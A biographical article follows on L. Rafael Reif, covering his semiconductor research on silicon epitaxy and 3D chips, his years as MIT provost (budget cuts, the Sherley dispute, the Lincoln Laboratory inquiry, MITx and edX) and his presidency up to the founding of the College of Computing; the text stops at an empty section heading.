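# L. Rafael Reif: from Venezuelan engineer to president of MIT

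## Education and semiconductor research, 1950–2004

L. Rafael Reif is a Venezuelan-American electrical engineer who served as the 17th president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from July 2012 to December 2022. Born in Maracaibo, Venezuela, in 1950, he studied in Venezuela and at Stanford University, joined the MIT faculty in January 1980 and spent most of the next 25 years researching how to make computer chips. He directed MIT's Microsystems Technology Laboratories in the 1990s, led the university's largest academic department, and became provost in 2005. Since leaving the presidency, he has returned to the faculty and written about American research, China and artificial intelligence. He has also sat on the board of the chipmaker TSMC.

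MIT's governing board, the MIT Corporation, elects the president, who runs the university. The provost is the chief academic officer. According to MIT News' *L. Rafael Reif selected as MIT's 17th president*, the provost is responsible for teaching and research programmes and for the recruitment, promotion and tenure of faculty. The provost also sets academic priorities with the deans and oversees Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT operates for the US Department of Defense.

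### From Maracaibo to MIT

Reif's parents were Ukrainian Jews who fled Europe in the late 1930s and lived in Ecuador and Colombia before settling in Venezuela. The family was short of money, and his father tried several ways of earning a living before turning to photography. According to Dizikes in *The engineer who opened doors*, the two eldest of the four sons went to work after elementary school.

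MIT News places Rafael, the youngest, in the first generation of his family to attend college, and Dizikes counts him as the second family member to go, after his next-oldest brother. IQ Latino's *Rafael Reif, the Venezuelan-American who presides over one of the top universities* describes how that brother, Isaac, decided to go to high school when almost nobody the family knew had done so, and later earned a doctorate in the United States. Rafael followed his brother's example in both.

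Reif enrolled at the Universidad Central de Venezuela, but the government closed it because of student riots, so he transferred to the Universidad de Carabobo in Valencia. The library there had a copy of *Electric Machinery*, a 1952 textbook on motors and generators by two MIT professors, Arthur Fitzgerald and Charles Kingsley. Students who could not afford books shared it. Reif did not know English and could barely understand the text, he told Dizikes, "but I could read the equations."

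Reif received his degree in electrical engineering in 1973 and worked briefly for an electronics company. According to Technica Magazine's *L. Rafael Reif, Ph.D*, the job left him feeling unchallenged. He then taught for a year at the Universidad Simón Bolívar in Caracas. He wanted to be a professor in Venezuela, which required a doctorate. He never applied to MIT because he did not think it would take a chance on him, and he considered California partly because he feared snow. When he reached Stanford in 1974, he spoke so little English that he wrote down the sounds he heard in lectures and tried to work out at home what they meant. He earned his master's degree in 1975 and his doctorate in 1979, then stayed for a year as a visiting assistant professor.

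Reif had a job waiting in Venezuela when Dimitri Antoniadis, whom he knew from Stanford, told him about an opening at MIT. Antoniadis had just joined the faculty there. Reif's brother Benjamin was a doctoral student at MIT, so Reif combined the interview with a visit. He accepted the offer at once.

### How a dopant reaches a growing film

Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly, so chipmakers add very small amounts of a dopant, an impurity such as arsenic, to control how well it conducts. A concentration of 10<sup>15</sup> arsenic atoms per cubic centimetre, typical of the films Reif studied, is about one arsenic atom for every fifty million of silicon. A transistor needs particular dopant concentrations at particular depths, and deviations change the voltages at which it switches or breaks down.

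One way to control the dopant concentration in silicon is to add the dopant as the silicon grows. In epitaxy, a thin crystalline film grows on a wafer and continues its crystal structure. At Stanford, hydrogen carried silane, a gas that supplies silicon, and a trace of arsine, which supplies arsenic, over a wafer at about 1070°C. Nobody could calculate well how a change in the arsine would affect the film. Reif studied this problem in his dissertation, *Doping Process in Silicon Epitaxy* (1979), and described the work with K. C. Saraswat, T. I. Kamins and M. Mandurah in a chapter of *Computer Aided Engineering of Semiconductor Integrated Circuits* (1978), a report by Meindl, Saraswat and colleagues. The report came from a military project to replace trial and error in chip design with calculation.

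The central experiment was simple. The group held the silane flow steady and changed the arsine flow abruptly, between a level that gave about 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> arsenic atoms per cubic centimetre and one that gave about three times as much. Then they measured the arsenic at each depth of the finished film. The concentration did not jump. It moved to its new level along an exponential curve:

$$N(x) = N_I + (N_F - N_I)\left[1 - e^{-(x-x_0)/L}\right]$$

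Here $N_I$ and $N_F$ are the old and new concentrations, $x$ is the height in the film above the wafer, and $x_0$ is the height at which the change began. $L$ is the decay length, the thickness of new silicon over which about 63% of the change takes place.

The decay length, $L$, was the same at growth rates of 0.6 and 1.3 micrometres a minute. If the lag had been a fixed time for the old gas to clear out of the reactor, $L$ would have been longer at the higher rate, because the film would have grown more in that time. The group concluded that, at these growth rates, the lag arose on the growing surface and not in the gas.

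Electrical engineers describe a filter or an amplifier by its transfer function, a rule that gives the output for any input. Reif and his colleagues treated the reactor in the same way, with the arsine flow over time as the input and the arsenic concentration at each depth as the output. An operator can then use the rule in reverse to find the flow that will produce a desired film. For the exponential response above, with decay length $L$, a film with profile $N(x)$ requires a flow that would, if held steady, give the concentration $N + L\,dN/dx$. To make the arsenic concentration rise steadily through the film, the operator therefore sets the flow for a concentration that is always higher than the film's current one by a constant amount. The equation also limits how sharply the concentration can fall. Even with the arsine shut off completely, it takes about 1.1 decay lengths of new silicon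 to drop to a third of its level, unless growth pauses.

A transfer function predicts the result without explaining the chemistry, so the group also built a physical model. Gas carries arsine into the reactor, and some of the arsine crosses the slow-moving layer next to the wafer, possibly losing hydrogen on the way. It sticks to the surface and breaks up, and the freed arsenic moves across the surface until it reaches a step or a kink in the crystal, where arriving silicon buries it. At each stage, what enters minus what leaves must equal what accumulates. These balances give seven linear differential equations.

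The same equations describe a circuit of resistors and capacitors, which an electrical engineer can read easily. Current stands for the flow of dopant, and voltage for the molar fraction of each dopant species. Each resistor represents one mechanism, such as sticking to the surface, and a large resistor marks a bottleneck. A capacitor represents a place where arsenic can build up.

In separate experiments, the group kept the arsine pressure constant and varied the growth rate. At low rates, the arsenic concentration approached a constant value set by thermodynamics, because the surface had time to reach equilibrium with the gas. Above about 0.6 micrometres a minute, reaction kinetics set the concentration. A surface reaction could not take in arsenic any faster, so doubling the growth rate spread the same amount of arsenic through twice as much silicon and halved the concentration.

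Wong and Reif (1985) later simplified the model to one first-order equation with three reactor-dependent parameters in *A trapping mechanism for autodoping in silicon epitaxy*. The simplified model also covered autodoping, in which dopant already on the wafer's surface contaminates the new film.

### Growing silicon at lower temperatures

At 1070°C, dopant atoms buried beneath the film diffuse through the crystal and blur the sharp boundary between two doping levels. Gronet, Sturm and colleagues at Stanford concluded that, as circuits shrank, new processes would have to minimise total exposure to heat. Lowering the temperature helps greatly because diffusion depends exponentially on temperature. For arsenic in silicon, with an activation energy of about 4 electronvolts, going from 1070°C to 775°C slows diffusion more than ten-thousandfold. Film growth also slows, but by far less.

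A film continues the crystal beneath it only if the surface is clean, and the usual cleaning steps were even hotter than film growth. The Stanford project had etched some of its wafers in hydrogen chloride at 1180°C before growing films on them. Other researchers, notably Suzuki and Itoh, had reported good films at 750°C using a plasma, an electrically excited gas, but nobody had established whether the plasma helped by cleaning the surface or by driving the deposition.

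At MIT, Reif and the graduate students Thomas Donahue and Wayne Burger tested the effect of cleaning the wafer separately from that of running a plasma during deposition. Reif reported the results to the US Army in *Low Temperature Epitaxial Deposition of Silicon by Plasma Enhanced CVD* (1984). They cleaned each wafer by bombarding it with argon ions for five minutes, using a 300-volt bias to pull the ions onto the surface, and then admitted silane with or without a plasma. At 775°C, smooth epitaxial films grew at 35 nanometres a minute without plasma and 45 with it. When they left out the argon cleaning or the bias, they got only polycrystalline silicon, a jumble of small crystals, which showed that epitaxial growth depended on the cleaning.

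The plasma did speed up growth at lower wafer temperatures. At 650°C, the lowest temperature at which the group obtained epitaxy, the film grew at 2.2 nanometres a minute without plasma and about 18 with it. At those rates, a film one micrometre thick takes about seven and a half hours without plasma and just under an hour with it. Reif called 650°C the lowest temperature yet reported for epitaxy by a purely thermal version of the process. The group studied films rather than finished transistors, and oxygen and carbon remained the main impurities in the films.

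Reif had competition from Meyerson, who grew highly perfect films at 750°C and above by a different method, described in *Low-temperature silicon epitaxy by ultrahigh vacuum/chemical vapor deposition* (1986). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made Reif a fellow in 1993 for "pioneering work" on low-temperature epitaxy. The 1984 experiment supports that description, provided the work is understood as one contribution among several.

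### Stacking circuits

By the 1990s, the wires on a chip had become as much of a concern as the transistors. Transistors get faster as they shrink, but wires become more resistive, and the longest wires were getting longer because chips were getting bigger. Rahman (2001) quantified the resulting delays in *System-Level Performance Evaluation of Three-Dimensional Integrated Circuits*, an MIT thesis that Reif supervised. In the 500-nanometre generation of chips, a signal took about a tenth of a clock cycle to travel the length of the chip's edge. In the projected 100-nanometre generation, the edge would be 20.2 millimetres long, and a signal would take 4.1 nanoseconds, or 7.2 clock cycles, to travel that distance on a wire without amplifiers.

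A three-dimensional integrated circuit shortens the wires by stacking layers of devices and joining them with vertical connections. If an idealised square chip 20 millimetres on a side is split into four equal square layers, each has a quarter of the area and is 10 millimetres on a side. A wire's delay depends on the product of its resistance and capacitance, which both grow with length, so delay grows with the square of length. Halving the length would therefore cut the delay to a quarter, reducing Rahman's seven cycles to fewer than two.

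Real chips gain less from shorter wires alone, because designers already break up long wires with repeaters, small amplifiers spaced every millimetre or two by Rahman's estimate. With regularly spaced repeaters, delay grows roughly in proportion to length, so halving a wire's length only halves its delay. Repeaters also draw power and, on Rahman's figures, could add as much as 20% to a microprocessor's area, so a stack that needs fewer of them saves both power and area. The vertical links add a little resistance and capacitance, and they take up room that other wires could use.

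To go beyond one idealised wire, Rahman and Reif (2000), in *System-level performance evaluation of three-dimensional integrated circuits*, estimated how many wires of every length a stacked chip would contain. They began from Rent's rule, an empirical pattern in real circuits:

$$T = kN^p$$

$T$ is the number of connections leaving a block of $N$ logic gates, and $k$ and $p$ are constants fitted to a type of circuit. With $k = 4$ and $p = 2/3$, a block of 1,000 gates has 400 connections to the outside. Applying the rule to blocks of all sizes gives a distribution of wire lengths, and stacking shortens the longest wires. According to Rahman's thesis, using two to four layers reduced wire length by 30–50%. With just two layers, the delay of the longest wires fell by a factor of 2.5 to 5. The shorter edge alone would have reduced the delay by less, but the stacked design also left room for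 wider wires.

The gain in overall speed was smaller. Fan, Das and colleagues, in *Three-Dimensional Integration*, a 2002 MIT laboratory report, estimated that two layers would either raise the local clock frequency by 15–25% or cut chip area by 20–30% at the same frequency. These figures come from models, and Rahman's tests of his own model on two existing flat processors suggest how reliable they are. His model predicted 345 megahertz for the Alpha 21164, which actually ran at 300, and 155 for a Pentium that ran at 200. These errors are about as large as the predicted gain in speed. Comparing two designs within one model cancels some of the error, but I would not rely on the exact percentages.

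To build such a stack, Reif's group, working with Anantha Chandrakasan's, made the layers on separate wafers and joined them with copper. In the planned process, an engineer fixes the upper wafer to a temporary handle, thins it from the back, presses its copper pads onto matching pads on the lower wafer, and removes the handle. The copper holds the wafers together and carries signals between them. The aluminium wiring already on the wafers limited the temperature to about 450°C.

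Fan and colleagues bonded test wafers coated with 300 nanometres of copper at 400°C for 30 minutes, then heated them in nitrogen at the same temperature for another 30 minutes. The group could not separate the pairs with a razor blade, and an electron microscope showed some copper grains extending across the joint. *Copper wafer bonding in three-dimensional integration*, another thesis from Reif's group, reports that the original interface disappeared after similar treatment. These experiments tested the joint and were still far from producing a working stacked processor.

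Heat was the hardest problem. Shorter wires use less power at a given speed, but designers who use that saving to run a faster clock raise the power again, and heat escapes less easily through several layers. Rahman expected faster stacks to need new kinds of cooling. Alignment was also difficult. The infrared method could place one wafer over another only to within about 3 micrometres, which Rahman thought good enough for the longer wires. Stacking also lowers yield, the share of chips that work, because one bad layer ruins the stack. If 80% of layers work, only 41% of four-layer stacks will work, before any losses in bonding. Fan and colleagues put the best number of layers at three or four.

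Reif did not originate three-dimensional integration, which Rahman says was first demonstrated in 1979. Banerjee, Souri and colleagues, including Reif's former Stanford collaborator Saraswat, made a parallel case for it. Light Reading's *IBM Claims 3D Chip Breakthrough* (2002) reported that IBM was bonding wafers of finished transistors. MIT News calls Reif an early proponent who did pioneering work, which seems fair.

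Like his method, the hybrid bonding in use in 2025–2026 joins copper directly to copper, without solder. Lay and Rahim (2023), in *Solder-less Fine Pitch Copper-to-Copper Bonding*, considered this approach the most promising for closely spaced connections. But hybrid bonding also joins the insulating material around the pads, and it requires polishing both faces extremely flat. The spacing between connections has changed even more. PatSnap's *Engineering Defect-Free Cu-to-Cu Hybrid Bonding at 1µm Pitch*, a page from a seller of patent-search software, treats connections less than 2 micrometres apart as the goal for the next generation. At that spacing, an error of 3 micrometres would miss the intended pad entirely.

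There is some evidence that the MIT recipe became a reference point for researchers. A review by Tang (2012) illustrates copper bonding with a sample made at 400°C for 30 minutes and annealed in nitrogen for another 30, then explains why engineers wanted lower-temperature methods. This is far from enough to show that today's production lines derive from work in Reif's laboratory.

### Etching gases, promotions and honours

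Reif's group also looked for replacements for some of the gases that chipmakers use to etch patterns into wafers, because those gases were thought to contribute to global warming. A substitute has to etch well without producing equally harmful emissions, so the researchers measured how well each candidate etched and analyzed the exhaust.

MIT promoted Reif to associate professor in 1983, gave him tenure in 1985 and made him a full professor in 1988. Technica Magazine reports that he gained "tenure as a full professor within five years", which combines the last two steps. He received a US Presidential Young Investigator Award in 1984 and, in 2000, the Semiconductor Research Corporation's Aristotle Award, which recognised his teaching and his influence on students' careers. He supervised 38 doctoral theses and co-wrote more than 350 papers. MIT's *L. Rafael Reif Full Biography* also records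 his election to the National Academy of Engineering and his 2004 appointment to the Fariborz Maseeh professorship of emerging technology.

Sources differ on the number of his patents. MIT News and the MIT biography both give 15, while Technica Magazine later gave 13. Because patents stay on an inventor's record, the lower figure probably reflects an older list or a different way of counting, and MIT's figure is the better one.

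## Laboratory director, department head and provost, 1990–2012

Reif moved into management gradually while keeping a research group. In 1990 he became director of the Microsystems Technology Laboratories, which several MIT departments share for research and teaching on very small devices. At an event covered by The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, he recalled having to set the laboratory's direction, make it better known and find the money to run it (*President Emeritus L. Rafael Reif holds fireside chat about his leadership experiences*, 2025).

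Reif also helped to organise research beyond MIT. The Semiconductor Research Corporation is an industry consortium that pays for university work on chips. MIT credits Reif with a key role in creating the consortium's Focus Center Research Program, which funded groups of universities to work together on long-range problems, and in launching the programme's Interconnect Focus Center. Interconnect is the wiring between transistors, and Reif hoped to reduce delays in that wiring by stacking circuits. MIT does not specify which decisions were his, so the size of his contribution is hard to judge.

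Reif left the laboratory in 1999 to become associate head of MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS). He became department head in 2004 and provost under President Susan Hockfield in August 2005.

### The budget before and after the crash

In *An Integrated Approach to MIT's Financial Future* (2009), Reif reported that MIT's central operating budget ran a deficit of $63 million in the 2007 fiscal year and $30 million in 2008, and that he expected it to balance in 2009. MIT News credits him with leading a "rebalancing" that removed a structural deficit of $50 million, one that would have persisted in ordinary years. The annual figures do not match that number exactly, perhaps because they include one-off items, but they show the same improvement.

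The financial crisis then reduced MIT's endowment, which had stood at $10 billion in June 2008. Reif was planning for about $7 billion. MIT spends roughly 5% of its endowment each year, so losing $3 billion would eventually take $150 million a year out of a budget of about $1.03 billion. Because MIT averages its payout over several years, the loss would arrive slowly, and Reif and his colleagues had time to plan the cuts they still had to make. In one of the finance office's simulations, the endowment lost 40% in the first year and 15% in the second, stayed flat in the third and then recovered. Without cuts, the deficit in that case would have grown from $20 million in 2010 to $158 million by 2013.

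Reif, Chancellor Phillip Clay and the treasurer, Theresa Stone, planned to cut $100–150 million from the budget over two to three years. Departments and offices found $58 million in cuts for 2010, exceeding the $50 million target. The endowment fell by 20.7%, less than feared, and Hockfield and Reif's *Fall 2009 letter to the community* lowered the overall target to $120–130 million and shortened the timetable to two years. MIT's *Budget Planning Update, March 2010* (2010) called for another $61 million in cuts for 2011. The cuts for the two years total $119 million, between 11 and 12% of the 2008 budget.

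The budget cuts hurt staff most. Hockfield and Reif counted 105 layoffs between January and September 2009, and The Tech's *Budget cuts target jobs, Athena printing, student life* (2011) put the number at 174 by the time MIT stopped budget-related layoffs in June 2010. The Tech also attributed $125 million in savings to those layoffs, but that would be more than $700,000 a job, so the figure is almost certainly the whole budget cut. The Cambridge City Council asked MIT and Harvard to stop laying people off and draw on their savings instead.

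Libraries cut a combined 27.5 opening hours a week, and their staff had to take unpaid leave. MIT Medical closed its inpatient unit for two months in the summer of 2010 and reduced its overnight care. Dormitory budgets fell by 10%. The athletics department dropped eight varsity sports. The Tech (2010) reported that this saved $300,000. But MIT raised its financial aid budget for undergraduates by 9.8% for 2009–10.

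Reif left many of the hardest choices to individual departments and offices. At a public meeting in the autumn of 2009, Stone could not say how many more people would lose their jobs, because MIT had no central plan for layoffs. Someone else asked whether units that had made their cuts early would benefit. The Tech (2009) reported that Reif again left this to the units and declined to set a university-wide policy. Local managers knew their operations best, but leaving decisions to them also made it harder for staff to find out who was responsible.

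The Institute-wide Planning Task Force, with about 20 students, 85 faculty members and 90 staff, looked for ways to save money without simply shrinking every office. MIT News later gave it much of the credit, noting that MIT had acted on 77% of the ideas. But in their *Final letter from Task Force Coordinating Team* (2011), MIT's Israel Ruiz and Martin Schmidt attributed only about $12 million of the $61 million cut for 2011 to the task force. Better purchasing was saving $3 million a year, and housing summer students in fewer dormitories saved $400,000. The rest of the $61 million came mainly from units spending less.

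Reif drew on this experience as president when the pandemic began. In *MIT's financial picture and our next steps* (2020), he wrote that MIT had built up its reserves after 2008 and so entered the new crisis in a better financial position.

### James Sherley and the inquiry into minority faculty

In December 2006, Reif told James Sherley, a Black stem cell scientist in biological engineering, that he would not overturn the department head's decision not to put Sherley forward for tenure. Sherley blamed racism. He also alleged a conflict of interest, because one of his recommendation letters came from a colleague with whom he was on openly hostile terms. The Tech (2008) reports that he threatened to starve himself outside the provost's office unless he received tenure and Reif resigned.

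Sherley began his hunger strike on 5 February 2007. According to The Tech's *Prof. Begins Hunger Strike, Says Racism Cost Him His Tenure* (2007), he planned to stand outside Reif's door on weekday mornings and to take only water, electrolytes and vitamins. He stopped after 12 days without winning tenure. Estep's *MIT Professor Ends Hunger Strike* reported that a review had found that racism played no part in the tenure decision. The dispute continued into May, when Reif told the faculty in *Provost Reif's Response to Sherley* (2007) that Sherley was claiming agreements with MIT that did not exist.

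Outsiders cannot judge whether the tenure decision was fair because MIT keeps tenure deliberations confidential. Reif cited that rule in his *Message to the MIT faculty* (2007) when he declined to discuss the substance of the decision. Sherley's protest had effects beyond his own case. His December letter prompted Reif to announce a committee on minority hiring, and in April 2007 Reif asked a group of professors to study how race affected recruitment, promotion and daily life on the faculty.

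In 2004 the faculty had voted unanimously to double the share of underrepresented minority (Black, Hispanic and Native American) professors within ten years, according to MIT's *Report of The Initiative for Faculty Race and Diversity* (2010). The Tech's *Recent Report Calls For More Awareness Of Faculty Diversity* (2010) gives their share as 4.5% in 2004 and 6% when the inquiry ended. MIT had made about a third of the planned increase in more than half the time.

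Paula Hammond chaired the committee and Lotte Bailyn led its research. The team surveyed the faculty, analysed salaries and traced the career of every professor hired between 1991 and 2009. According to MIT, the team also conducted 93 interviews: 47 with current minority professors, 11 with minority professors who had left, and 35 with white and Asian colleagues matched to the first group by sex, tenure and field.

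Minority professors made up 8.5% of those hired from 1991 to 2009 but only 6% of the faculty. The committee took this as a sign that MIT was losing them early. By itself the comparison is weak, because many of the older professors had arrived before 1991, when hiring may have been different. MIT's figures on promotion are better evidence. They follow assistant professors hired between 1991 and 2004 to their first promotion, which usually comes after about five years and does not bring tenure:

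| Group | Number hired | Promoted |
|---|---:|---:|
| White | 436 | 75% |
| Asian | 80 | 79% |
| Underrepresented minority | 38 | 55% |

The gap remained after the researchers controlled for sex, year of hire and department. The minority group was small, and seven or eight more promotions would have closed the gap. Even so, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. Among assistant professors hired up to 2000, 48% of white, 45% of Asian and 31% of minority faculty eventually won tenure. Among those who got past the first promotion, 63% of white and 58% of Black professors won tenure, but only 40% of Hispanic professors did.

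The interviews suggested mentoring as one possible reason. Among untenured professors, 28% of the minority group had better-than-average mentoring experiences, against 56% of the comparison group. Those groups had only 25 and 18 people, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual test. Hammond, Bailyn and colleagues, in *Report of the Initiative for Faculty Race and Diversity*, found that MIT also hired heavily from its own students and a small set of other universities. Some departments, including chemistry and mathematics, had hired no minority professors in two decades, according to eCampus News' *MIT lags in hiring, promoting black, Hispanic faculty, internal report says* (2010).

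The committee recommended wider searches, formal mentors for junior faculty and more accountability for departments. Reif created an office for an associate provost for faculty equity and, according to MIT News, took a personal interest in recruiting. He deserves credit for commissioning and publishing a study with uncomfortable numbers about his own administration. It would take data from later cohorts to tell whether those steps narrowed the promotion gap.

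### The Lincoln Laboratory dispute

Reif inherited another dispute, over a review of missile-defence software. In June 1997 the Pentagon launched a sensor to observe a mock warhead and nine decoys in space. The contractor TRW then used the data to test software meant to distinguish the warhead from the decoys. A former TRW employee sued, alleging that the company had exaggerated what its software could do. The government asked a team of five, including two scientists from Lincoln Laboratory, to check the software. In a classified report, the team judged it well designed and mostly sound.

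In 2001 Theodore Postol, an MIT professor of science and national security policy, called that report fraudulent after working from a draft with the secret passages blacked out. Reif's predecessor as provost, Robert Brown, asked Edward Crawley, another MIT professor, to conduct a preliminary inquiry. Crawley's first draft found no evidence of misconduct. After Postol sent detailed objections, Crawley removed that conclusion, listed six unresolved questions and recommended a full investigation. In 2003 the Missile Defense Agency refused to let MIT's chosen investigators see the classified documents, and the case stalled.

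Two months after becoming provost, Reif asked a committee to find out why the case had taken so long. *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006) identified the agency's refusal as the main obstruction. By the time the committee reported in May 2006, the case was moving again because MIT and the Pentagon had agreed in March that the Pentagon would investigate. Brendan Godfrey, who directed the Air Force's research office, spent nine months on the case with Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, as adviser. They interviewed nearly 50 people and could see the secret files.

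In *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, Godfrey (2007) agreed with Postol that the sensor had not cooled to its proper temperature and that the review team had left this out. Godfrey concluded that the team should have included it. But federal rules limit misconduct to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Godfrey did not consider the omission misconduct, because the team had written for about ten readers and people involved in the test already knew about the sensor.

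Godfrey similarly treated the team's decision to analyse 17 seconds of the flight as a matter of professional judgement. He thought about seven more seconds were usable. The software still picked out the warhead during those seconds, although it rated one decoy as increasingly likely.

In his *Letter and report on investigation into research misconduct* of 30 March 2007, Reif ruled that neither Lincoln scientist had committed academic misconduct. "The report basically verifies every allegation I have made," Postol told The Tech for *Lincoln Lab Not Guilty of Fraud, DoD Says* (2007), adding that he could not understand how Godfrey had still found no misconduct. In The Tech's *MIT's Missile Defense Cover-Up* (2008), he accused the MIT Corporation of impeding the investigation by falsely claiming that information was secret.

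Postol's most specific complaint was about a letter that Charles Vest, then MIT's president, sent to Senator Carl Levin in 2004, before Reif was provost. Vest had declined to release Crawley's report because of its classified content, yet the Pentagon published an unclassified version in 2007. This supports Postol's point that MIT could have told Congress more, but it does not show that MIT caused the long delay. A full investigation needed the underlying files, and Godfrey himself criticised the Pentagon for failing to start one within a reasonable time.

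Reif based his ruling on Godfrey's findings. Its weakness is that the Pentagon was investigating a review of its own programme. Augustine had also sat on the MIT Corporation and had worked with organisations involved in the case, which he disclosed. The ruling did not settle whether the missile defence would work, which was outside Godfrey's remit.

### Institutions overseas

As provost, Reif also expanded MIT's work with foreign governments. In 2007, MIT helped create the Masdar Institute, a graduate school for energy and sustainable technology in Abu Dhabi. The emirate merged it into Khalifa University ten years later. In Singapore, MIT and the government set up a research centre, the Singapore-MIT Alliance for Research and Technology, and a university, the Singapore University of Technology and Design, both of which still operate.

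In 2011, MIT helped found the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, a graduate university near Moscow. MIT withdrew in February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### MITx and edX

When Reif became provost, he expected online learning to grow. MIT had begun putting its course materials on the web through OpenCourseWare four years earlier. In 2007 the administration asked Daniel Hastings, the dean for undergraduate education, to explore online tools for students on campus. More groups followed in 2010, including one to consider certificates for people off campus. Reif talked to professors across many departments to build support and went ahead even though some disliked the idea. MIT announced MITx in December 2011. The computer scientist Anant Agarwal led the development of the platform.

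In *MITx: MIT's Vision for Online Learning*, Reif (2012) gave the faculty his reasons for MITx. He wanted to improve teaching on campus, use the platform to study how people learn, and reach the many capable people MIT could not admit, since it took fewer than 10% of its undergraduate applicants. He also feared that for-profit companies would come to dominate online education. He argued that MIT had an obligation to offer a not-for-profit alternative and should do so immediately. The software would be open source, so other universities could use it free of charge, while learners would eventually pay an affordable fee for a certificate.

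Woodie Flowers, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering, thought MITx was the wrong project for MIT. In *A Contrarian View of MITx* (2012), he distinguished training, such as learning calculus, from education, such as learning to think with it. He argued that software could do much of the training but that education needed close work with an expert. He therefore wanted MIT to spend heavily on a few superb digital replacements for textbooks and keep students' time on campus for education. He estimated that 250,000 American first-year students failed calculus every year, at a cost of $500 million, and that investing $100 million might halve the failure rate. MITx seemed to him to offer quickly made courses with badges. He also hoped MIT would do nothing to undermine companies that were trying to help young people learn, which put him at odds with Reif.

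Others were less hostile. The Tech's *MITx targeted in Newsletter* (2012) described the faculty newsletter's editors and the faculty chair, Samuel Allen, as optimistic but concerned about how MIT would carry out the plan and how it would affect teaching on campus. Later that year, Ruth Perry wondered in *HumanitiesX* who was "going to profit from online education in the long run".

By then MITx had become part of edX, a not-for-profit platform that MIT and Harvard had announced on 2 May 2012 and would own and govern equally. Each university committed $30 million in institutional support, grants and donations, according to MIT News' *MIT and Harvard announce edX*. Agarwal became edX's first president.

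The first course, "Circuits and Electronics", ran that spring with video lectures, interactive problems, online laboratories and a discussion forum. The researchers behind *Studying Learning in the Worldwide Classroom* (2013) followed its students, and infoDOCKET, a library news site, reprinted their count:

| Stage | People |
|---|---:|
| Registered | 154,763 |
| Tried the first problem set | 23,349 |
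| Reached the midterm | 10,547 |
| Passed the midterm | 9,318 |
| Took the final exam | 8,240 |
| Earned a certificate | 7,157 |

Fewer than 5% of those who registered earned a certificate. But registration was free and carried no commitment, and about 85% of registrants never tried a problem set. Of those who did, 31% finished. More than 7,000 people passed a demanding engineering course, which is an achievement, though the number is much smaller than the enrolment figure that MIT publicised. Later courses drew fewer finishers. The first 17 courses from Harvard and MIT on edX produced 43,196 certificates in a year, according to *HarvardX and MITx* (2014), or about 2,500 each.

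EdX stayed not-for-profit for nine years. In 2021, when Reif was president, MIT and Harvard sold it for $800 million to 2U, a publicly traded company that helped universities run online degrees. The proceeds went to a nonprofit, now called Axim Collaborative, which also maintains the open-source software. 2U struggled with its debts, filed for bankruptcy in July 2024 and emerged that September as a private company that still owned edX. The platform has continued to charge for certificates, with financial help for some learners who cannot afford them, as edX's *Online Courses from SDG Academy* explains.

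Reif had presented creating a not-for-profit competitor to commercial online education as an obligation, but MIT and Harvard sold theirs to a commercial company, 2U. His other aims fared better. People outside MIT can still take its courses, and other universities can still run the software for free. Perry had asked who would profit. 2U's shareholders did not, because they lost their investment in the company's bankruptcy.

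## President of MIT, 2012–2022

Susan Hockfield announced her resignation in February 2012, and a 22-member committee began searching for her successor. It listed more than 100 candidates, according to MIT News. Hockfield had come from Yale and her predecessor, Charles Vest, from the University of Michigan, but this time people across MIT wanted someone who already knew the institute. The Tech's *Selecting Reif for president* (2012) reported that the committee had chosen Reif by 28 April, four days before MIT and Harvard announced edX. "It was Rafael's to lose when he came in to interview," said Barrie Zesiger, a member of the MIT Corporation. The Corporation elected him on 16 May, and he took office on 2 July.

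### The College of Computing

By 2018 about 40% of MIT students were majoring in computer science, alone or with another subject. In *A step into the future*, Reif (2018) told the MIT community that this demand had led him to start planning a new college. He also argued that artificial intelligence (AI) was opening new research in every discipline while creating ethical problems that society was not ready to handle. MIT's five schools therefore needed a shared structure for computing.

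Some of MIT's senior leaders thought a new college would be too expensive and complicated. Reif took the idea to leaders of the data science industry, who liked it. He told an audience that those conversations gave him "the sense to hurry up", The Tech reported.

MIT announced the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing in October 2018 as a $1 billion commitment. The college is named for Stephen Schwarzman, the chairman and co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, who gave $350 million. MIT News' *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future* reported that MIT had raised another $300 million, leaving $350 million still to raise. The college's *MIT Reshapes Itself to Shape the Future* later put the total at $1.1 billion.

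The money would pay for a building and 50 new faculty posts. Half the new professors would work on computing itself, and the other half, the "bridge" faculty, would hold joint appointments in the college and in departments elsewhere at MIT. MIT had about 30 departments, so there would be fewer joint posts than departments.

Several professors doubted that the College of Computing would work as a bridge between computing and other fields, according to The Tech's *Faculty share opinions on College of Computing in meeting, forum* (2018). Jacob White of EECS thought the main challenge would be that professors working in both computing and another field had "two allegiances". Isaac Chuang, who already worked in both physics and EECS, said he was "waiting for the bridge to collapse". Ian Hutchinson, a nuclear engineer, asked how raising the status of computing would relieve a department that already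 had too many students.

Faculty also objected to the speed of the announcement. The provost, Martin Schmidt, replied that MIT needed to declare its goal before working out how to reach it. MIT presented three drafts of an organisational plan to successively wider groups, the last to the whole faculty, and put the plan into effect in January 2020 (MIT, 2020).

The plan made fewer changes than the announcement had suggested. EECS became part of both the new college and the School of Engineering, with three overlapping units: electrical engineering, computer science, and artificial intelligence and decision-making. The department continued to run its existing degree programmes. The Operations Research Center, which MIT Better World's *A College for the Computing Age* lists among the college's members, also stayed partly in the business school. Sharing units spared MIT a fight over breaking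 up its largest department, but the college depended on units that also answered to another dean.

In *Prepare students for a future of artificial intelligence*, Reif (2019) wrote that he wanted graduates to be "AI bilingual". A biologist or an urban planner would know how to use AI in their own work, and a computer scientist would be just as fluent in the ethics and cultural values that should govern it. He also called on the US government to fund AI research for at least a decade. The launch plan provided more for the technical side of this goal than for ethics. It promised fellowships, seed grants and forums on ethics but reserved none of the 50 posts for ethics, although a joint appointment could go to a philosopher.

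According to The Tech's *#They Knew protesters rally against MIT's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein* (2019), speakers at a campus rally in September 2019 denounced Schwarzman for his role in the housing affordability crisis. Schmidt had promised the faculty that Schwarzman would have "no voice" in the college's academic structure. That promise addressed the risk of interference, but not the protesters' objections to where MIT's money came from and whom MIT honoured for it.

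### The Engine

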